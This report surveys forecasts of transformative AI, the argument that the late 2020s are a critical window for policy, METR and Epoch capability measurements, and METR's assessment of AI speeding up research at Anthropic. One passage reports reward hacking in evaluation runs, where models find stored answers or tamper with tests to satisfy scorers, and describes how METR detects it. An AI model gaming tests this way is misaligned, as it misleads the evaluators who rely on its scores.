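# Timelines to transformative AI and the argument that the late 2020s are a critical window for geopolitical decisions

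## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Over about five years, forecasters have moved their estimates for human-level AI from the middle of the century toward the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, a US research organisation. Some people conclude from this shift that the choices states make about AI before about 2030 will matter far more than later ones, which is known as the critical-window argument. A critical window is a period in which a decision can change the outcome much more, or much more easily, than the same decision would later.

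### Four premises

In full, the argument runs:

1. There is a substantial chance of transformative AI by about 2030.
2. Transformative AI would shift power between states, and between people and AI, in ways that are hard to reverse.
3. States can shape the outcome more before it arrives than after.
4. The measures they need take years to prepare.

The conclusion is that decisions of the late 2020s deserve exceptional priority.

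In early 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said he expected AI that would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Toby Ord quotes the remark in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) as a prominent example of a forecast of very short timelines. It also illustrates premise 2, since a government that controlled such AI would gain power relative to its rivals, and if nobody controlled it, power would pass from people to the AI. This does not establish premise 3, because even an irreversible change might be one that no state has much ability to steer beforehand.

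Premise 4 puts the deadline for action before the technology arrives. If transformative AI arrives in 2033 and a treaty with inspections takes five years to negotiate and equip, governments have to start in 2028. So someone whose best guess is well after 2030 can still accept the conclusion. But premises 1 and 4 are also in tension, because the sooner the technology comes, the fewer of the slow measures will be ready. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues warn that if these leaders are right, events may overtake much of the preparation. They treat this as "an argument for urgency", but it is also an argument for measures that governments can set up quickly.

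Another response is to buy time. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July 2026 plan for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, so that reaching superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan is intended partly to give governments enough time to work out policy. Other people accept the same four premises but want their own country to move faster, so the premises determine how much priority AI should get but not what to do about it.

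### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added three more concrete tests, any one of which is enough:

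- AI can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
- AI can perform, unaided and at about the cost of a human, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

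Most readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended, like the "4th industrial revolution" that people often predict, according to Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser. His *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* shows the intended scale by charting six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. On these charts, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death or the two world wars.

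The other milestones concern what AI can do, whatever effect it has had so far.

| Milestone | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | One kind of work inside AI companies |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The whole of AI research |
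| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work | Breadth of ability |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Breadth and height of ability |
| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect on the world |

The two research milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They differ in what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder builds experiments quickly, but people may still have to decide which ones are worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes those decisions as well as the best human in the company. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a test for each. If the Automated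 Coder were sent back to the present day and replaced all the company's human programmers, the work would have to go as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI, while the system used at most 5% of the company's computing power. The Superhuman AI Researcher must pass that test and also match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best, using a further 1% of the computing power.

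From there the group models an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI that improves AI. The end point is superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In some of its simulations, going from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power arrives. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects going from AGI to superintelligence to take years at least, because of friction in putting AGI to use, breakthroughs that are still missing, and the time it takes to build computing capacity.

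AGI is the loosest of these terms. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a lower bar than a definition covering nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts depend heavily on wording. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term for this reason. When it forecasts "AGI", it usually means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

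Neither transformative AI nor AGI implies the other. AI that sped up a few important sciences could transform the world while remaining poor at much else, and one company could have AGI for years before society changed much. The writer Scott Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right, as Sarma and colleagues observe. The gap matters for premise 1 because that premise is about AI's effects, while much of the evidence for it is about AI's abilities. It may matter less for premise 2, since an AI that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks can alter the balance of power between two states long before most firms have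 bought it.

### Why the median is the wrong number to watch

A full timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, with some probability left for the far future. Ord discusses the one Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave for expert-level AGI. Its mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on AGI by then. The median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail on one side, since AGI could arrive decades after 2028 but cannot arrive before today.

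Confusing the most likely year with the median has led to misreporting. The AI Futures Project set its scenario *AI 2027* close to the year its authors considered most likely. When the group updated its forecasts, several newspapers compared that year with the new median and so overstated the delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects these reports. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

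Even the median can mislead policymakers. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have almost a two-thirds chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord compares such a government to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but changes nothing because experts also find it credible that it won't.

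The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030, *L* the harm it would do to an unprepared state, *r* the share of that harm which early preparation would avert, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile, on this crude account, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The median arrival date does not appear in this calculation. If *L* is 100, *r* is one tenth and *C* is 1, a 20% chance gives an expected benefit of 2, which is twice the cost. A 5% chance gives 0.5, which is half the cost, so the state should not spend the money. Two forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2060 should give the same advice about this decision if both put 20% on arrival by 2030. Defence planners already reason this way, preparing for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely.

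The hardest term to estimate is *r*. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a forecast of 20% about whether a given course of action would change anything. Premises 3 and 4 have to establish that it would. If *L* is large enough, the formula justifies almost any expense, so its results are only as reliable as the estimates of *r* and *C*.

Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, puts *p* at about one in five for the next five years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Higher estimates are often for milestones that are easier to reach than an AI-driven industrial revolution. For example, in AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, one author gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030,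 assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### From Good to the short forecasts

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, which proved wrong, but his argument is still in use.

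Half a century later, Karnofsky made AI risk a funding priority on the basis of much less certainty. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and conceded that the estimate rested on undocumented conversations. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, then tried to make such estimates more rigorous. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and projected when somebody could afford that much. Its median estimate was 2050. In 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* drew on this and other work to estimate a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also made an early form of premise 4, arguing that no field of experts on the question existed and that waiting for one to form and agree would waste years in which action counted.

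Two forecasters' estimates show how far opinion then moved. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was around 2070 (reconstructed later from a looser statement). It was 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The median estimate of Eli Lifland, of the same group, went from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. Both chose to work on short timelines, so they are a poor sample of experts. The wider crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus also shortened its estimate, from about 50 years away to about five, over five years.

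Forecasts have moved in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), the Metaculus date for AGI slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, after AI models trained to reason through mathematics and code turned out to be less useful elsewhere than hoped. Lifland's median went back to 2035. At the end of the year, coding agents appeared that could finish substantial projects alone, and sentiment swung back toward short timelines. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had just published an episode explaining why timelines were getting longer, and he says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published (Wiblin, 2026).

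### AI in December 2026 against the definitions

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Yet only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026).

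The AI systems of 2026 are not transformative by their effects so far, because no change on the scale of Muehlhauser's charts has happened. But Karnofsky defined transformative AI by what it precipitates, which could come later, so historians might one day decide that the decisive system already existed in 2026.

The mathematics comes closest to meeting Karnofsky's test about science, but a proof that a computer can check is a special case, and the test requires AI to perform every function of a scientist in developing a technology that changes the world. His test about jobs concerns what AI can do, so low adoption does not show that AI fails it. Difficulty with messy work does count against AI on this test. In July 2026 Wiblin found models still struggling to run a shop or a café, which involves handling staff, suppliers and paperwork. On surveillance, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial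 Intelligence* (2019) had already said that governments with enough money could watch whole populations, and that whether they did so depended more on politics than on technology. The paper still placed such effects far below Karnofsky's bar.

Whether AI has reached AGI is disputed. At the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball held that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence because people could do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Much stronger models have come out since, and the answer now depends heavily on whether AGI must be able to do "most" valuable work or "nearly all" cognitive work. The doubters probably still have the better case under the second definition. Superintelligence is further off because it requires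 AI to far outperform the best humans in almost every area, and AI does so only in some.

It is easy to declare too early that AI has reached the Automated Coder level. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, but a company can have AI write most of its code and still need the engineers who decide what to build. A better measure is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work. In AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift for programmers at AI companies was about 2, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Kokotajlo also thought that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months. At that pace, the uplift would be roughly 3 by December.

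## How fast measured capabilities are rising

Kokotajlo's uplift figures are one forecaster's estimates. Many forecasters use measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before, though mainly on work that a computer can check.

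### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, in which one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original 2025 paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

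AI models then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each model works inside software that lets it use tools, and it gets six separate runs at every task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it processes. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the task's length. One way to write it is

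P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which works out at *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. The gap is large in practice: METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%.

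AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR looked at OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

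### The trend since 2019

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the series using a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table below uses those estimates where they exist and METR's older ones for the first three models. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from a summary by Globaia.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
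|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
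| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | about 17 hours | above METR's reliable range |

METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the larger task suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Switching suites lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the measured growth between them faster.

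METR published new test results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests included tasks much longer than any in the earlier suites. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had charted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but that slowdown has not appeared.

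Suppose the best model in November 2026 has a 50% horizon of one working week. Reaching a working year of 50 weeks would take about 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months, until July 2028, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than 39 months, until March 2030, if it doubles every seven. The horizon would reach ten working years in July 2029 at the faster rate and in February 2032 at the slower one. The gap between the two forecasts is therefore 19 months for the first target and 30 months for the second, and it grows by 3.4 months with each further doubling.

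An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today is half a week, each date comes one doubling later, which is 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven on the slow one. But requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the dates considerably. If the 50% horizon is about 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, as in the first estimates for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon reaches a working year about 14 months later than the 50% horizon on the fast trend and about 27 months later on the slow one. Forecasters who use time horizons in their models also have to decide what length and reliability would amount to an Automated Coder, and the trend doesn't determine either.

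### How Epoch merges benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and each one is informative for only a few years. At first, a bad model and a terrible one both score zero, and later every good model scores close to full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining benchmarks into a single scale. If some models have taken an easy test and a medium one, and others have taken the same medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test make it possible to compare all of them.

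The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. Its statistical method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. To calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark, Epoch subtracts the difficulty from the ability, multiplies the result by the slope and applies a logistic function. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

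The lead changed hands quickly in autumn 2026. Lee reported a record overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra also set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch later put Astra's overall score at 169. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. According to an Epoch data insight from September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 a year before Fable 5.2, so the best score rose by about 20 points in the latest twelve months.

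The ECI ranks models well, but its points have no natural unit. A claim that progress on the index has doubled in speed is right only if going from 150 to 160 is as big a step as going from 130 to 140, and that depends on Epoch's choice of benchmarks and curve. Time horizons do have a natural unit, hours of human work, but a re-analysis described below shows that they have a similar problem.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

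Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. However, people who look for a change in slope in a short, noisy series are likely to find one. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the claim more rigorously by checking which curves could predict results they had not been fitted to.

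The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, which for METR's data means a constant doubling time. Others bent upward, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another option used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

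Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Using separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that AI companies have not trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have made any acceleration harder to detect.

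The shape of the acceleration matters for timelines. If a new training method moved progress from one straight line to a steeper one, it is reasonable to extrapolate at the new, constant rate until the method stops producing gains. If progress is itself speeding up further progress, even the 3.6-month doubling time is too long. Epoch could not settle this, because on any single measure several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines. METR's comparison, on data up to March 2025, favoured a constant doubling time over a hyperbola, but most of the period of faster progress came later.

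### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Kinniment and colleagues find rapid improvement but warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. Just 31 tasks in the January suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success drops off, so a much longer time horizon can fit the data equally well. This is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. Small choices in the analysis then matter too. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

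By June, the suite could no longer establish an upper limit on every model's ability. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not find its limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In addition to its tests, METR drew on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

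Some runs also pass through reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work, for instance by finding a stored answer or tampering with the test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to correct the scores. In the January revision, METR also changed or dropped tasks that were easy to cheat on. Because there are so few long tasks, how reviewers judge a handful of runs can change a model's horizon by hours.

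The shorter tasks are a weak spot too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and recomputed the horizons for 26 models. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range after GPT-4, so a doubling time measured from 2023 probably makes progress look somewhat faster than it was. The models of 2025 and 2026 are well beyond that range.

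*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times that METR uses to measure task length. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

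Another worry is that companies may train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* objects that 14 prompts dominated the discussion of AI in 2025. It also points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could, even by accident, raise its models' measured time horizon by training them on similar tasks. New tasks reduce this problem for a while.

### Clean tasks and messy work

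Even if the horizons were exact, they would describe tasks that are much cleaner than most jobs. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and work that can't be scored this way. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the code might finish a task rated at two hours in far less time. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in its suite, and that performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

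The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess, and none of the designs was clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a test closer to ordinary employment, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

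*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the time horizons implied by benchmarks with those implied by OpenAI's and Google's published data on how AI performs on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Staff may also give AI tasks that nobody could finish, which would make the internal figures too low. Anthropic has not published comparable data, though METR estimated in November that AI had about doubled the pace of progress there.

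A large gap between benchmarks and real work need not change timelines much if the ratio stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by 18 months on the fast trend and by about three years on the slow one. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem for short timelines, because performance on real work would then be improving more slowly than the benchmarks. Naam says the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would imply.

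Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, and another OpenAI figure suggests the opposite. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On the logistic curve above, with *b* set at 1, that rise means the horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. The calculation is rough because the mix of tasks may have changed. The two results are compatible if the tasks AI can complete half the time are getting longer quickly, while the tasks it can complete reliably are getting longer slowly. METR has also found exponential growth in fields outside software, though the horizons differ widely between fields and were also measured with benchmarks.

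### Open problems in mathematics

Between September and November 2026, AI produced mathematical results that nobody had known how to prove. This shows that the rise in scores reflects more than practice for tests, because even FrontierMath, the very hard benchmark that Epoch uses in its mathematics index, consists of problems whose answers somebody already knows.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). In October OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof also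 settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved in November with a proof found with AI.

METR's scale can't measure these results because no human expert had ever finished the tasks, so nobody knows how long they would take one. The agents also used far more computing than METR's tests allow. Ten thousand of them worked for 88 hours, which equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. A time horizon measured with one agent on a limited budget may therefore understate what a company can do when it spends heavily on a single problem.

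But a formal proof is also the easiest kind of work to check, because a program can confirm each step. A large team of agents can therefore make thousands of mistakes and keep only what passes. The proofs are strong evidence of what AI can do when success is easy to verify, but weak evidence of how well it can run a café or negotiate a treaty. AI research falls between these cases. A program can measure within minutes whether new training code runs faster, but a company may need months to learn whether it chose the right experiment.

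## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI can change how fast AI improves without being good at every part of this work. If it saves researchers time, the next model arrives sooner, and that model saves them more time. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which machines do all of the research. But the loop can also fade out, and researchers can get a lot of help from AI without progress speeding up much.

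### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

A simple growth model shows the difference. Let *A* be software efficiency, the capability a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *E* be all the research work it has put in so far. Suppose that each doubling of *E* yields *r* doublings of *A*:

*A* = *E*^*r*

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed number of computers. Each time software efficiency doubles, those computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so work accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. With twice the workforce, it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

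| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Software can't improve without limit, so the model must stop applying at some point, but progress could become very fast before then. With *r* below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

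The need for computing power makes the condition stricter, because researchers can't test their ideas without it. Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises labour and computing power each to an exponent that reflects its importance, then multiplies the results. If the two matter equally, doubling the AI workforce on the same computers raises research output by only 41%, and the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of computing power, the limit would be stricter still, since there would soon be none left for extra researchers to run experiments with.

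Training each new generation of AI could take months, which is another obstacle according to Forethought's study of whether automated research could cause an explosion in software alone. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but thinks companies could plausibly work around them, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. In the model, if each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many experiments, the condition is again that *r* is above 1.

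All this assumes that AI does the research on its own. In 2026 people still do much of it, so the evidence so far is about how much faster they make progress with AI's help.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic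 gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

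The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

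Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can judge the AECI trend for themselves, but they have to rely on METR's assessment of AI's role.

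METR discloses some reasons for caution about its own position. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

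Governments are in much the same position as other readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to see the full report and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2x, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated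 from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

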